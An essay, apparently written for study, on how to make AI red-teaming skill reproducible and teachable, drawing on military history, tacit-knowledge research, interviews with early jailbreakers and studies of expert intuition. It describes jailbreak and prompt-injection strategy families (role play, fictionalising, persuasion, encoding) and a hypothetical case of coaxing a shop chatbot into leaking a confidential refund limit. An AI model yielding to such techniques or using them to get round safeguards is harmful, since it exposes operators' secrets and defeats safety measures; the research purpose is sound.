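# Making AI red-teaming skill reproducible and teachable

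## What AI red teaming is and what a method for it must do

AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave, on behalf of people who want the faults fixed. Most of it now concerns generative AI, systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or code on request. A tester usually types something, reads the reply, adjusts and tries again. Some testers are much better at this than others, and they often cannot say what they do differently.

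A hypothetical shop runs a customer-service assistant built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce more text. The shop's instructions to the model, which customers never see, let the assistant approve refunds of up to £80 by itself and require it to pass larger ones to a person. The shop keeps the limit confidential because customers who knew it would trim their claims to fit. It asks a tester to find out whether the assistant will reveal the limit, and after twenty minutes of conversation the assistant does. The tester writes a page of notes, and the next morning a colleague uses them to try to get the same result.

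The *target* is the model or system under test, with its settings and surrounding safeguards, including here the shop's instructions and any filter on the replies. The *threat model* describes who the attacker is, what they want and what access and resources they have. Here, the attacker is a customer with a web browser and a free evening who wants to make a dishonest claim. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training or filters should prevent. If nothing was in place to stop the assistant revealing the limit, the tester found a fault without needing a jailbreak. The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. In this example, the judge must decide whether it counts as success if the assistant states £80, hints that small refunds go through automatically, or makes up a figure of £100. A *strategy* is a general approach, such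 as posing as a member of staff, and a *technique* is one concrete way of carrying it out. A *protocol* is a set of written instructions for planning, running, judging and reporting the whole exercise, which the tester's page of notes does not yet provide.

### From war games to chatbots

The term "red teaming" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union.

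*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by a Defense Science Board panel advising the Pentagon, defines red teaming broadly. The panel included devil's advocates, teams that play the enemy, and outside advisers with independent judgement, because an organisation sets up all of them to challenge its own plans. The board's chairman called the Pentagon's record with such teams "mixed at best". The panel attributed much of the difficulty to organisational culture and some of it to people. It wrote that many very talented individuals lack the temperament or motivation for the work, and called choosing members for the most ambitious teams "high-order handicraft".

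But the same panel described a programme that shows newcomers can do useful red teaming when somebody frames the problem well. Since the early 1990s, the US missile defence organisation had been assigning small groups of young officers and civil servants, most of them recent engineering graduates, to defeat American missile defences. They had no classified information and no special knowledge of countermeasures, and each mission used new people. Several of the devices they built worked well enough to go into flight tests. However, the panel could not tell whether the programme had changed much in missile defence itself.

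The panel recommended a best-practice guide and courses at military colleges, taught by successful red-teamers. Military organisations have since written extensive guidance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) gives worked examples of formal analytical techniques, such as the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which a team checks each piece of evidence against several rival explanations. These techniques help a team reason about a plan or a problem, but they don't specify what a tester should type to a chatbot.

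Computer security adopted red teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began to send independent evaluators against classified systems. Private companies were slower to adopt it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes how hackers, whom firms had been more likely to threaten than to reward, became security professionals; in 1998 the US Senate invited members of one hacker collective to testify. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now describes a red team as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation. Its purpose is to improve security by showing what a successful attack would do and which defences work.

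Security professionals distinguish red teaming from penetration testing, which looks for exploitable weaknesses in a particular system. A red team also examines the people and procedures around the system. Some security professionals therefore object to how AI developers use the term. One told Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 practitioners and participants in red-teaming events, that much of the current AI work was "just scanning for normal things" that developers should have checked before release. Majumdar and colleagues similarly complain that testing a finished model comes too late to question the decisions behind it. This criticism has merit, since a red team in the older sense would ask why the shop put a secret in the model's instructions at all, when ordinary software could have checked the refund amount. But someone still has to discover that the assistant leaks the secret,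 and that part of the work depends most on the individual tester.

AI developers adopted the practice quickly. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. In 2022 Google DeepMind used one language model to generate test cases against another, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its models. In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON held a public contest to attack models from eight developers. Two months later a US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

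### What carries over from security testing

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming and should adopt its practices and tools. They mean rules of engagement, which set in advance what the testers may touch; structured threat modelling; shared tool libraries; and coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a fault works out with the affected parties when and how to make it public. All of these would be as useful to the shop as they are to a bank.

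A systematic review covered 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported planning before the engagement or scanning the system for weak points, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. These findings may overstate the difference in practice, since researchers writing about a new attack have little reason to describe how they prepared for it.

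Other things carry over less well. An ordinary software vulnerability tends to be an isolated mistake, such as a wrongly set access control, and a small code change often removes it once found. Sinha and colleagues point out that AI models fail in ways nobody predicted, often for reasons that are hard to establish, and that many well-known weaknesses have no known fix. They recommend treating such a weakness as a class and each working attack as one instance of it. If the shop blocks the tester's wording and the attack then fails on a retest, the shop has therefore learned about that wording but little about the weakness.

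Chance also affects the result, because a language model normally builds its reply by drawing each next fragment of text from a probability distribution. The same message can get a refusal once and reveal the refund limit the next time. If the tester's attack works four times in ten, a colleague who repeats it once, word for word, will probably fail, even though neither of them has done anything wrong. Conventional software has intermittent faults too, but its testers can usually hope to find the condition that triggers them.

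It can also be unclear what counts as a fault. One practitioner whom Singh and colleagues interviewed described model failures as cases where a human would say "this shouldn't have happened", but that doesn't specify whose judgement counts. Security testing involves a value judgement too, because a vulnerability is something that allows a breach of a security policy, and somebody had to choose the policy. Usually, however, the system's owner can settle the matter. The shop can declare the refund limit secret, but it can't settle by declaration whether the assistant's joke to an angry customer was offensive.

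### The 2024 review and its axes of disagreement

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, gave the first broad account of how little the field agreed on. Several of them later worked on the comparison with cyber red teams, so the two papers are not independent. They searched news stories and public reports for real exercises and analysed six: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its Gopher model, two by Anthropic on early versions of Claude, and the DEF CON contest. They also collected 104 research papers by keyword search and by following references, and sorted them by approach. They compared their own conclusions with public comments that NIST had invited on the executive order.

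| Approach | What the testers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | People write the attacks and assess the replies by hand | 20 |
| Brute force with AI | AI models help to generate test cases or to spot bad replies | 42 |
| Algorithmic search | A program keeps altering an input until a fault appears | 14 |
| Targeted attack | Testers go after one part of the system, such as its training or its handling of rare languages | 28 |

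All of this was called red teaming or something similar. Feffer and colleagues found that practices differed in their purpose, the artefact tested, the setting (people, resources and methods) and the decisions that followed.

A few organisations had a definite question, for example about risks to national security, but more of them asked testers to look for "harmful" behaviour in general. They hoped that a loose brief would bring variety, but some testers with little time kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce. Some experts received versions without safety guardrails, while most testers saw only the guarded product. Crowdworkers and contest participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two developers reported six or seven months of continuing work before release. Because the exercises varied so much, a difference in findings between two of them is very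 weak evidence of a difference between the models.

The decisions were the least clear part of the exercises. Only three of the six led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, and only one of those three led to a full dataset, which contained 38,961 attacks. Nobody published the complete cost. None of the six ended in a decision to withhold the model, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems the testers found.

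The review acknowledges that it could cover only what companies chose to disclose, and that practice inside the companies may have been more orderly. It still finds red teaming useful, because in all six cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The review objects to presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk, which it says would "verge on security theater".

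Feffer and colleagues also sorted the papers by whether people agree about the harm. They called a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about its definition or its danger, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if they agree, as with leaks of private data. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive ones, 14 with both and two with neither. They concede that the two types shade into each other. For example, they class phishing messages as consentive, yet companies commission such messages to train staff to recognise phishing. The proportions still matter for reproducibility, because most of this research dealt with risks where two careful judges can disagree about the same reply.

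The review ends with a bank of questions for teams to answer before, during and after an exercise. One is whether others could reconstruct or reproduce the activity. The question takes up a single line, and the review does not explain what reproducing the activity would mean.

### Three tasks and three standards

Turning a skill into a method involves codifying it, validating it and passing it on. Codifying means putting knowledge into a form that others can use without its author, such as a text, a template or software. Validating means testing whether people who use that form get the intended results. Passing it on means that other people, or programs, become able to do the work. A team can easily do some of these without the others. For example, it may have a protocol that nobody has ever tested, or a script that produces a leak every time without its user learning anything about the next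 target.

Success also comes in degrees, which the refund case can illustrate. *Repeatability* means that the same team gets the same result when it runs the same test again. When the target behaves probabilistically, "the same result" has to mean a similar rate. If the tester gets the limit in eight of twenty conversations on Monday and nine of twenty on Tuesday, the result is repeatable.

*Replicability* means that a different team gets a consistent result by following the same protocol. The colleague, working from the page of notes, gets the limit in one of twenty conversations. The notes give the opening message and the general idea, but they omit which replies made the tester change approach, perhaps because the tester never noticed doing so. The tester could keep repeating the result for weeks while nobody else could reproduce it. If the two of them then work out what was missing and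 rewrite the notes, and the colleague gets the limit in seven of twenty conversations, they have replicated the result, or at least made a fair start.

*Transfer* means that a method still works with new people, new targets or new goals. A method can fail to transfer even after two experienced testers have replicated it. The colleague might try the improved notes on a hotel's booking assistant and find that they don't work there. They might also fail on the shop's own chatbot when the goal changes from the refund limit to a staff discount code. Or they might fail for a new recruit who has never tested a chatbot, because they rely on experience that both earlier testers happened to have.

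Which standard matters most depends on the user's purpose: the shop only wants its own assistant fixed and doesn't need transfer, while someone who trains red-teamers needs transfer above all. None of the three standards guarantees that a finding is correct. If both testers count invented figures as leaks, they will agree closely and both be wrong. The same problem affects the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved under a stated rule.

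Successful red teaming also leads to fixes that change the system being tested. Once the shop moves the limit out of the model's instructions, nobody can replicate the original finding on the live system. A team that wants others to check its work has to keep a copy of the original target, or at least a full record of its version and settings along with the conversations.

A red-teaming protocol can fix the threat model, the judge's rule and what the tester must record, and still leave the tester free to decide what to try next. Singh and colleagues, drawing on military writing, argue that standardisation would weaken a red team, whose value lies in standing outside an organisation's routines. They quote a US Army text, according to which uncertain and complex environments demand "more than just a standard response from a checklist". The worry is reasonable, since a team that always runs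 the same tests will find the same faults. But that text is a handbook for teaching red-teamers, so the people who issued it clearly thought some of the skill could be written down.

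## What red-teamers know but have not written down

The colleague who could not get the refund limit was working from notes that left something out. The tester may have omitted it to save time, to keep an advantage, or because they had never noticed doing it. Depending on the reason, the remedy might be more time, a better incentive, or having somebody watch the tester work. Philosophers and sociologists have studied such gaps for over sixty years as *tacit knowledge*, meaning knowledge that a person uses but has not stated or cannot fully state.

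### Polanyi's account

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". He had already worked it out in more detail in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), starting with people who can ride a bicycle. They know how to keep their balance, but they may have no idea how they do it, or a wrong one.

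Polanyi explains this by distinguishing *focal* awareness of what we attend to from *subsidiary* awareness of what we rely on while attending to it. A batsman attends to the ball while relying on the bat, and misplays the stroke if he looks at the bat instead. Similarly, when we recognise a face, we attend to the person and rely on features we could hardly list. Polanyi also cites an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect a shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked to identify them.

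A tester who reads a chatbot's refusal and senses that it is worth pressing further may be doing something similar. The tester attends to the conversation and relies on its details, perhaps the length of the reply or an apology in it. If a colleague asks what prompted the hunch, the tester might sincerely name the wrong detail.

Polanyi thought analysis had some use. Motion studies, which break a skill into its movements, can identify parts that the performer could not name, and trainers can use the results. But a pupil who has learned the parts still has to discover how to coordinate them. Medical students, for instance, may be unable to use a textbook's lists of symptoms until they have practised at the bedside. According to Polanyi, all instruction leaves a gap like this, and a pupil who bridges it has discovered something that the teacher could not tell them.

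Polanyi went further and held that all knowledge ultimately rests on tacit knowing, because a statement is useless to someone who doesn't understand it. This is probably true, but it applies as much to a recipe for boiled eggs, which most people can follow, as to a red-teaming protocol, so it doesn't explain why some written instructions fail. Looking at competent people who tried to follow written instructions helps show which ones fail and why.

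### A laser and a crystal

The sociologist Harry Collins found such a case in the spread of a new gas laser, the *TEA* (transversely excited atmospheric) *laser*. A Canadian defence laboratory got it working in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The hard part was passing an even electrical discharge through gas at high pressure, where electricity tends to jump across in an arc. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

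*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports interviews at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and at five North American laboratories that had been the source of the knowledge. Nobody Collins interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Respondents twice described failing to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

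Rivalry was part of the explanation. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that the information in a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who did not know what to ask left without the information they needed.

But openness did not always help, because the laboratories with working lasers did not know which features mattered. One laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that everyone had thought insignificant. For another design, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used aluminium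 banister rail, and both lasers worked. The written instructions were too strict about one feature and left out others that mattered, and readers could not tell where the instructions were wrong.

Collins concedes that a new experimental field is unusually good for showing this. The sapphire case has the same limitation, but Collins could follow it more closely. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, and for about twenty years a group at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures.

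*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a group at Glasgow University finally repeated the measurement. In 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group was still convinced that the Russians were right, because it had seen how carefully they worked. Its members spent three weeks on their own trying twenty ways of suspending a Russian crystal, but measured no more than about 20 million. The Russian physicist checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned in 1999 with another one, and after a further week the group measured more than 100 million.

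Much of the skill was in hanging the crystal from a thread without losing energy to the thread. The Russians had published that a fatty film between the two was important, and had even suggested pork fat, but they had not said how much to use, and there is no vocabulary for the right amount. In Glasgow their colleague demonstrated two methods of greasing the silk thread, one of which was to run it across the bridge of his nose. He also halved the time spent pumping air out of the chamber, which allowed many more trial runs. Above all, the group learned patience. They had tended to accept a value that came up several times in one morning, whereas he would keep varying the set-up for days.

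Collins therefore proposed that scientists report how hard a result was to get, including how many runs the first success took and how many a practised team still needs. A red-team report could give the same information in two sentences. A reader who fails to reproduce a finding in five conversations would then know whether to doubt it or keep trying.

### Why knowledge stays tacit

The sapphire paper lists five kinds of knowledge that people pass on by personal contact. They range from tricks of the trade that someone conceals to abilities that people use without knowing how, such as speaking a native language. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins later settled on three kinds, distinguished by what prevents people from explaining what they know.

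*Relational* tacit knowledge could be described with enough effort, but stays tacit because whoever has it is keeping it secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. *Somatic* tacit knowledge concerns what our bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. The performer cannot describe it, but scientists could in principle. *Collective* tacit knowledge depends on taking part in a society, and Collins sees no foreseeable way to make it explicit. In one of his examples, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

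The kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, which makes them hard to separate. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins adds that relational knowledge "looks and feels just like the other kinds" until somebody makes it explicit. Much of what the laser builders lacked was relational, although they had to travel to get it. So when a red-teamer sincerely says "it's just intuition", we learn very little about whether anyone could write the knowledge down.

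### Interviews with early jailbreakers

The fullest evidence on how red-teamers think comes from the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023; final version in *PLOS ONE*, January 2025) reports interviews from December 2022 and January 2023 with 28 people who had been getting language models to misbehave. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each of them for further names. Participants included professors, a professional security tester, an artist, and someone who worked in inventory at a cannabis farm.

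The recordings ran to 1,603 minutes, or nearly an hour per person. After the first interview, the researchers began asking participants to share their screens and attack a model while talking through what they were doing, to bring out tacit knowledge. They analysed the interviews using *grounded theory*, which builds a theory from what participants say instead of testing one chosen in advance. They attached 265 different labels to more than 2,000 passages, then grouped the labels into 16 categories. One interviewee joined them in this work, which added useful knowledge but made the analysis less independent.

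The participants did not even share a name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, and others offered alchemy, spellcasting and fairness evaluation. Inie and colleagues chose "LLM red teaming" (an LLM is a large language model) because of five characteristics:

- The participants were seeking the limits of a model, usually by trying to get something that its makers did not want it to produce.
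- They meant no harm, by their own account.
- They wrote their prompts by hand.
- They relied on each other's discoveries, even when they belonged to no formal team.
- They had an "alchemist mindset", in that they mixed things together to see what would happen without claiming to know why it worked.

Two of these partly reflect what the researchers chose to study. They focused on manual work and left out automated attacks, and people who publish their jailbreaks under their own names are unlikely to be criminals. The alchemist mindset is more informative. A few participants rejected the word "toolbox" because people usually know what a tool will do. One compared their methods to a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents.

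### The taxonomy

Inie and colleagues sorted 324 passages about methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, under five headings. In the table, *prompt injection* means inserting text into the input so that the model treats it as an instruction from the system's developer. *Meta-prompting* means asking the model itself for help with the attack.

| Category | What the tester does | Strategies | Techniques |
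|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Changes the form of the input, for example its style or encoding | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylising | 15 |
| Rhetoric | Uses moves that might persuade or mislead a person | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | 5 |
| Possible worlds | Describes a setting in which different rules apply | Emulation; world building | 3 |
| Fictionalising | Borrows a familiar genre, story or character | Switching genres; re-storying; role play | 7 |
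| Stratagems | Exploits chance, or knowledge of how models work | Scattershot; meta-prompting | 5 |

The total of 35 counts one technique twice because it belongs to two strategies. Most of the technique names came from the participants, while the researchers named the strategies. Participants could therefore describe specific techniques more readily than the strategies behind them, and the interviews put some of their unspoken knowledge into words that other people can use.

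The taxonomy is still far from a method. Inie and colleagues define a strategy as including awareness of when and why to use an approach, but they mostly describe what each approach consists of. They did not measure how often the approaches worked. They note that most categories in later taxonomies, some based on collections of prompts, overlap with theirs. This overlap suggests the families are real, but it doesn't show whether knowing them makes anyone a better tester.

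One participant had organised part of the work more systematically. They listed ten or twenty angles of attack along one side of a grid and sensitive attributes such as race, gender and age along the other, then tested the combinations to see where the model was most likely to fail. A newcomer could draw up such a grid on the first day, but would need longer to learn what to write in each cell and what to try after a refusal.

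### Intuition and poor records

Participants called that second part intuition. One described being able to make "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Another described a trance-like state of trial and error that could last an hour or two. Participants did most of their planning during the attack, which Inie and colleagues connect with *reflection-in-action*, Donald Schön's term for rethinking a problem while working on it. They had no clear stopping point and stopped when the output seemed good enough.

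Most participants kept no organised record of their prompts or the model's replies, and many said they should. One described their system as "internally in my brain", supplemented by jumbled notes and documents. A few were more orderly, including one who scored models on a spreadsheet. The community stored its knowledge mainly in screenshots scattered across Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, though some participants had, on their own initiative, collected and annotated examples on a blog. Professional red-teamers from different companies shared an invitation-only Slack group. One recalled that their team had first used an academic framework, then gone "back to square one" with language models and built new tools, as Twitter users were doing.

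Even good records would have gone out of date quickly, because developers kept updating their models to block known attacks. During the study, participants saw approaches stop working from one week to the next. By the time Inie and colleagues wrote up their results, many of the techniques participants had demonstrated no longer worked on the most popular models. They observe that techniques often go out of date sooner than strategies. This is plausible, because a developer can block a particular wording more easily than every possible use of fiction or persuasion. One participant likewise expected that attacks exploiting real ambiguity about what is appropriate would keep working longer than direct commands to ignore the rules.

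Nobody in the study measured these lifespans, but later interviews weakly support the idea. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China for *Organization Matters*, and one of them still named role play as a strategy. This shows that the approach was still in use, but not how well it worked.

An exact prompt is easy to record and follow, but it may be useless within weeks. A strategy may stay useful for longer, but the reader has to turn it into a technique that suits the target, which takes the tacit knowledge Polanyi described. A sensible record would include the strategy, a dated example prompt, and a note on why the tester expected the prompt to work.

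The study has other limits. Its participants attacked the models of late 2022, which were far weaker than today's. The researchers recruited people because they were visible online, and 24 of the 28 were men. They approached twelve practitioners who were not men, but only four agreed to an interview. They also did not test anyone's skill. One participant could not remember a model that had withstood the team's attempts, but there were no figures to check this against. The 28 may well have been among the best at the time, but the study shows only what prominent jailbreakers said and demonstrated.

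### Tacit, or just unrecorded?

Inie and colleagues say that red-teaming depends on tacit knowledge and warn that automation would lose part of it. A sceptic could reply that nothing in the interviews is deeply tacit. On this view, the participants had jumbled notes because they were busy or disorganised, and the researchers wrote down 35 techniques after less than 27 hours of conversation.

Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge help show how much of this is right. The jumbled notes, the screenshots and the closed Slack group are all relational knowledge, as is any habit a tester has never thought to mention. Physical skill, the obvious form of somatic knowledge, hardly matters, since attacking a chatbot takes no more dexterity than writing an email. Snap judgements are harder to classify. They may rest on cues that testers pick up but can't name, as with the nonsense syllables, or testers may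 simply never have had to explain their judgements.

The sense of what people find offensive, persuasive or harmless is the best candidate for collective knowledge. Testers need it both to devise a plausible story and to judge the model's reply. The participants disagreed about whether a model that produces racist remarks is doing serious harm. A list of forbidden words would not settle that disagreement, for much the same reason that Collins's bread machine cannot distinguish acceptable loaves from unacceptable ones.

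So the sceptic is probably right about most of the missing material, but knowledge that is "merely unrecorded" can still be hard to record. The laser builders lacked plain facts about transformers and electrodes, and they could not get them from colleagues who had not realised those facts mattered.

Some red-teamers may also keep what they know secret. Lynch (2013) argues in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* that the blurred line between tacit and explicit knowledge can be used strategically, for instance by a profession that wants to protect its autonomy. A consultant who sells red teaming has some reason to call the skill an art. We can't tell how common this is from the sample that Inie and colleagues recruited, because it consisted largely of people who liked to share.

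Later researchers had trouble reaching the others. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts for testing models. They invited 16 people from industry, and three agreed. They chose interviews partly because companies' red teaming is often confidential, and academic projects tend to stay confidential until publication. Ren and colleagues note that concern for their reputation also gives organisations a reason not to disclose their results. More than half of the people in Ren and colleagues' own sample had under a year's experience, so it cannot make up for the missing experts.

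Interviews and observation also reveal different things. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues accept that watching people work can uncover tacit habits, but argue that it does not reveal the reasons and trade-offs behind their choices. To keep interviewees from giving an idealised account, they asked about datasets and articles the interviewees had already published. In the earlier study, Inie and colleagues combined the two methods in screen-sharing sessions, but they report no systematic comparison between what participants said they did and what they did on screen.

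An experiment could separate the possibilities better than further interviews. An experienced tester, well paid and with no reason to hold anything back, would write down everything they know about attacking a fixed copy of a target. A researcher would then watch the tester at work, ask about each change of approach, and add whatever the text had left out. One group of newcomers would get the tester's original text, a second would get the expanded text, and a third would get the expanded text and spend a few days working beside the tester. All three groups would then attack the same target in enough conversations to compare their success rates.

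If the tester's own text is enough for newcomers, the knowledge was only secret or unrecorded. If they need the expanded version, the tester had been using knowledge without noticing it, but it could still be written down. If those who worked beside the tester do better than the other groups, that would suggest something was missing from both texts. They would also have had more practice, though, so the other groups would need equal time with the target. The researcher could test for collective knowledge by recruiting some newcomers from a different language and culture and checking whether they do worse on goals that involve offence or persuasion than on goals such as extracting a number.

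If a newcomer succeeds using only the text, that proves the knowledge can be written down. Failure would be less conclusive, because it would show only that this text was not good enough, and a more skilful interviewer might have produced a better one.

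## When expert intuition can be trusted and how to draw it out

An interviewer can spend days getting a tester's intuition onto paper, so it makes sense to check first whether the intuition is reliable. A tester who feels sure they can tell which refusals are worth pressing may have learned something real about chatbots, but they would feel just as sure if they were remembering three successes and forgetting thirty failures.

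### When a hunch deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) identifies two conditions that skilled intuition needs. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues with a stable relationship to what happens next, even if nobody can name them. The person must also have had a proper chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on these conditions after working together for several years, although Kahneman was known for showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong and Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition served them well.

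A fire commander's hunch about a roof deserves more trust than a trader's hunch about a share, because a building that is about to collapse probably gives some sign of it, while buyers would already have acted on any public sign that a share was about to rise. The trader's confidence is little evidence that the hunch is right. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he understood each one. He kept feeling this even after reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

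Red teaming can meet the first condition, a regular environment, even if chatbots behave randomly. Kahneman and Klein count poker as regular because a good player can recognise a favourable bet, even though that bet may lose. Likewise, an attack that works four times in ten may be a favourable bet. The condition depends on whether some choices reliably beat others in a way that an experienced person can foresee.

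There is direct evidence that experts choose attacks better than chance. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 random combinations of known attack components with 500 combinations guided by experts. A combination counted as a broad success if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subject areas. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided combinations and 6.3% of the random ones met this standard, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46.2% and 1.8%, or about 26 to 1. The experts did better largely by concentrating on a few components that worked and leaving out those that contributed nothing or got in the way.

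However, the experts mostly found the same weak points as chance did. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten pairings of model and subject area by success rate, and the two methods gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. Neither method produced a broad success against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so it tested what experts know about attacks in general but not whether they can interpret a refusal, the intuition testers talk about most.

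Red-teamers get fast feedback, but it can mislead them. A chatbot answers within seconds, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right. If a shop's chatbot invents a limit of £100 and the tester believes it, though, the tester has practised getting the chatbot to make things up.

Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for settings that teach people the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he made his predictions come true. A red-teamer can make a milder version of this mistake. For example, a tester might send ten more messages whenever a refusal sounds hesitant and give up whenever it sounds firm. The hesitant refusals will lead to more leaks, if only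 because they got more attempts, and the tester will conclude that hesitant refusals are easier to break. The tester can check this by pressing some of the firm refusals just as hard.

In a review of professions that Kahneman and Klein cite, the psychologist James Shanteau listed stable subject matter among the things that help expertise develop. But developers keep updating their models, so some of what a veteran tester has learned will be true only of models that nobody uses any more. A hunch that has held up across several generations of models deserves more trust than one formed during a month of heavy testing on a single model.

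Even experts are usually expert in only part of their job. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A red-teamer finds out in seconds whether a message worked, but may wait months to learn whether a released model caused harm, if they ever do. So there is more reason to trust a tester's judgment that a reply is worth pressing than the same tester's judgment that a model is safe to release.

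An employer can easily test the first kind of claim. Before sending each message, the tester writes down how likely it is to make the assistant yield. After a few hundred messages, someone compares the forecasts with the results. If messages rated at 60% succeed no more often than those rated at 10%, the interviewer doesn't need to record the tester's intuition.

### Recognition and practice

Klein's account of how good intuition works came from interviews with fire commanders in the 1980s. The commanders usually thought of only one option before acting, and it was usually good enough. Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. Klein and MacGregor (1988) call this process *recognition-primed decision making* and describe three forms of it in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*.

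In the simplest form, the commander recognises a familiar type of situation and responds in the usual way. For example, a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor, so the commander calls for more crews. In the second form, there is time to check the plan, and a rescue leader pictures it once or twice before giving the order. In the third form, the check shows that the first idea won't work. A commander who had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass thought of the usual harness and saw that it would not work. He rejected another standard device as well, then pictured using a ladder belt and went ahead with it. He considered the three options one at a time, without comparing them with each other.

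When experts recognise a situation, they know what to do next, what they can hope to achieve, what to watch and what to expect. The same could be true of a tester who recognises a familiar kind of chatbot reply. The expectation is especially useful because a reply that violates it is a sign that something unusual is going on. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice such anomalies as a mark of real expertise. They also endorse the economist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". By one estimate, chess masters can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

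A fire commander acts on the first workable idea because the building is burning, but a red-teamer with a fixed copy of the target can compare several. They can save the conversation, try one reply, then go back and try another. Recognition may still supply the best first candidate.

Researchers have found a similar pattern in work closer to red teaming. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka et al., 2019) studied 16 reverse engineers, who work out what a program does by taking it apart. Experience helped them decide where to look first, recognise familiar functions and likely vulnerabilities, and choose how to run the program in their heads. The study's design drew on earlier work on expert decision-making, so the resemblance to Klein's model is not fully independent support for it. *Hackers vs. Testers* (Votipka et al., 2018) interviewed 25 software testers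 and freelance hackers. The two groups followed similar steps but got different results, largely because their experience had taught them different things about security. If the same is true of red-teaming chatbots, a newcomer given only a list of steps will lack most of what makes an expert effective.

People acquire this stock of patterns through practice, but researchers disagree about how much of expert performance practice explains. The psychologist Anders Ericsson used the term *deliberate practice* for exercises, usually designed by a teacher, that target a particular weakness and allow immediate feedback and repetition. In a 1993 study of violin students in Berlin, he and two colleagues estimated that the best had practised alone for about 7,400 hours by age 18, compared with about 3,400 for students training as music teachers. They attributed most of the difference in performance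 to practice.

Later work has weakened that claim. In 2014 Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined the results of 88 studies and found that practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sport, 4% in education and under 1% in the professions. Ericsson objected that many of these studies had counted activities that did not meet his definition. The figure for the professions is also the hardest to interpret, since professional performance is difficult to measure. Even so, years on the job are a poor credential for a red-teamer. Ericsson's distinction between practice and mere experience remains useful, because a tester can spend every evening repeating an attack that already works and get very little practice in his sense.

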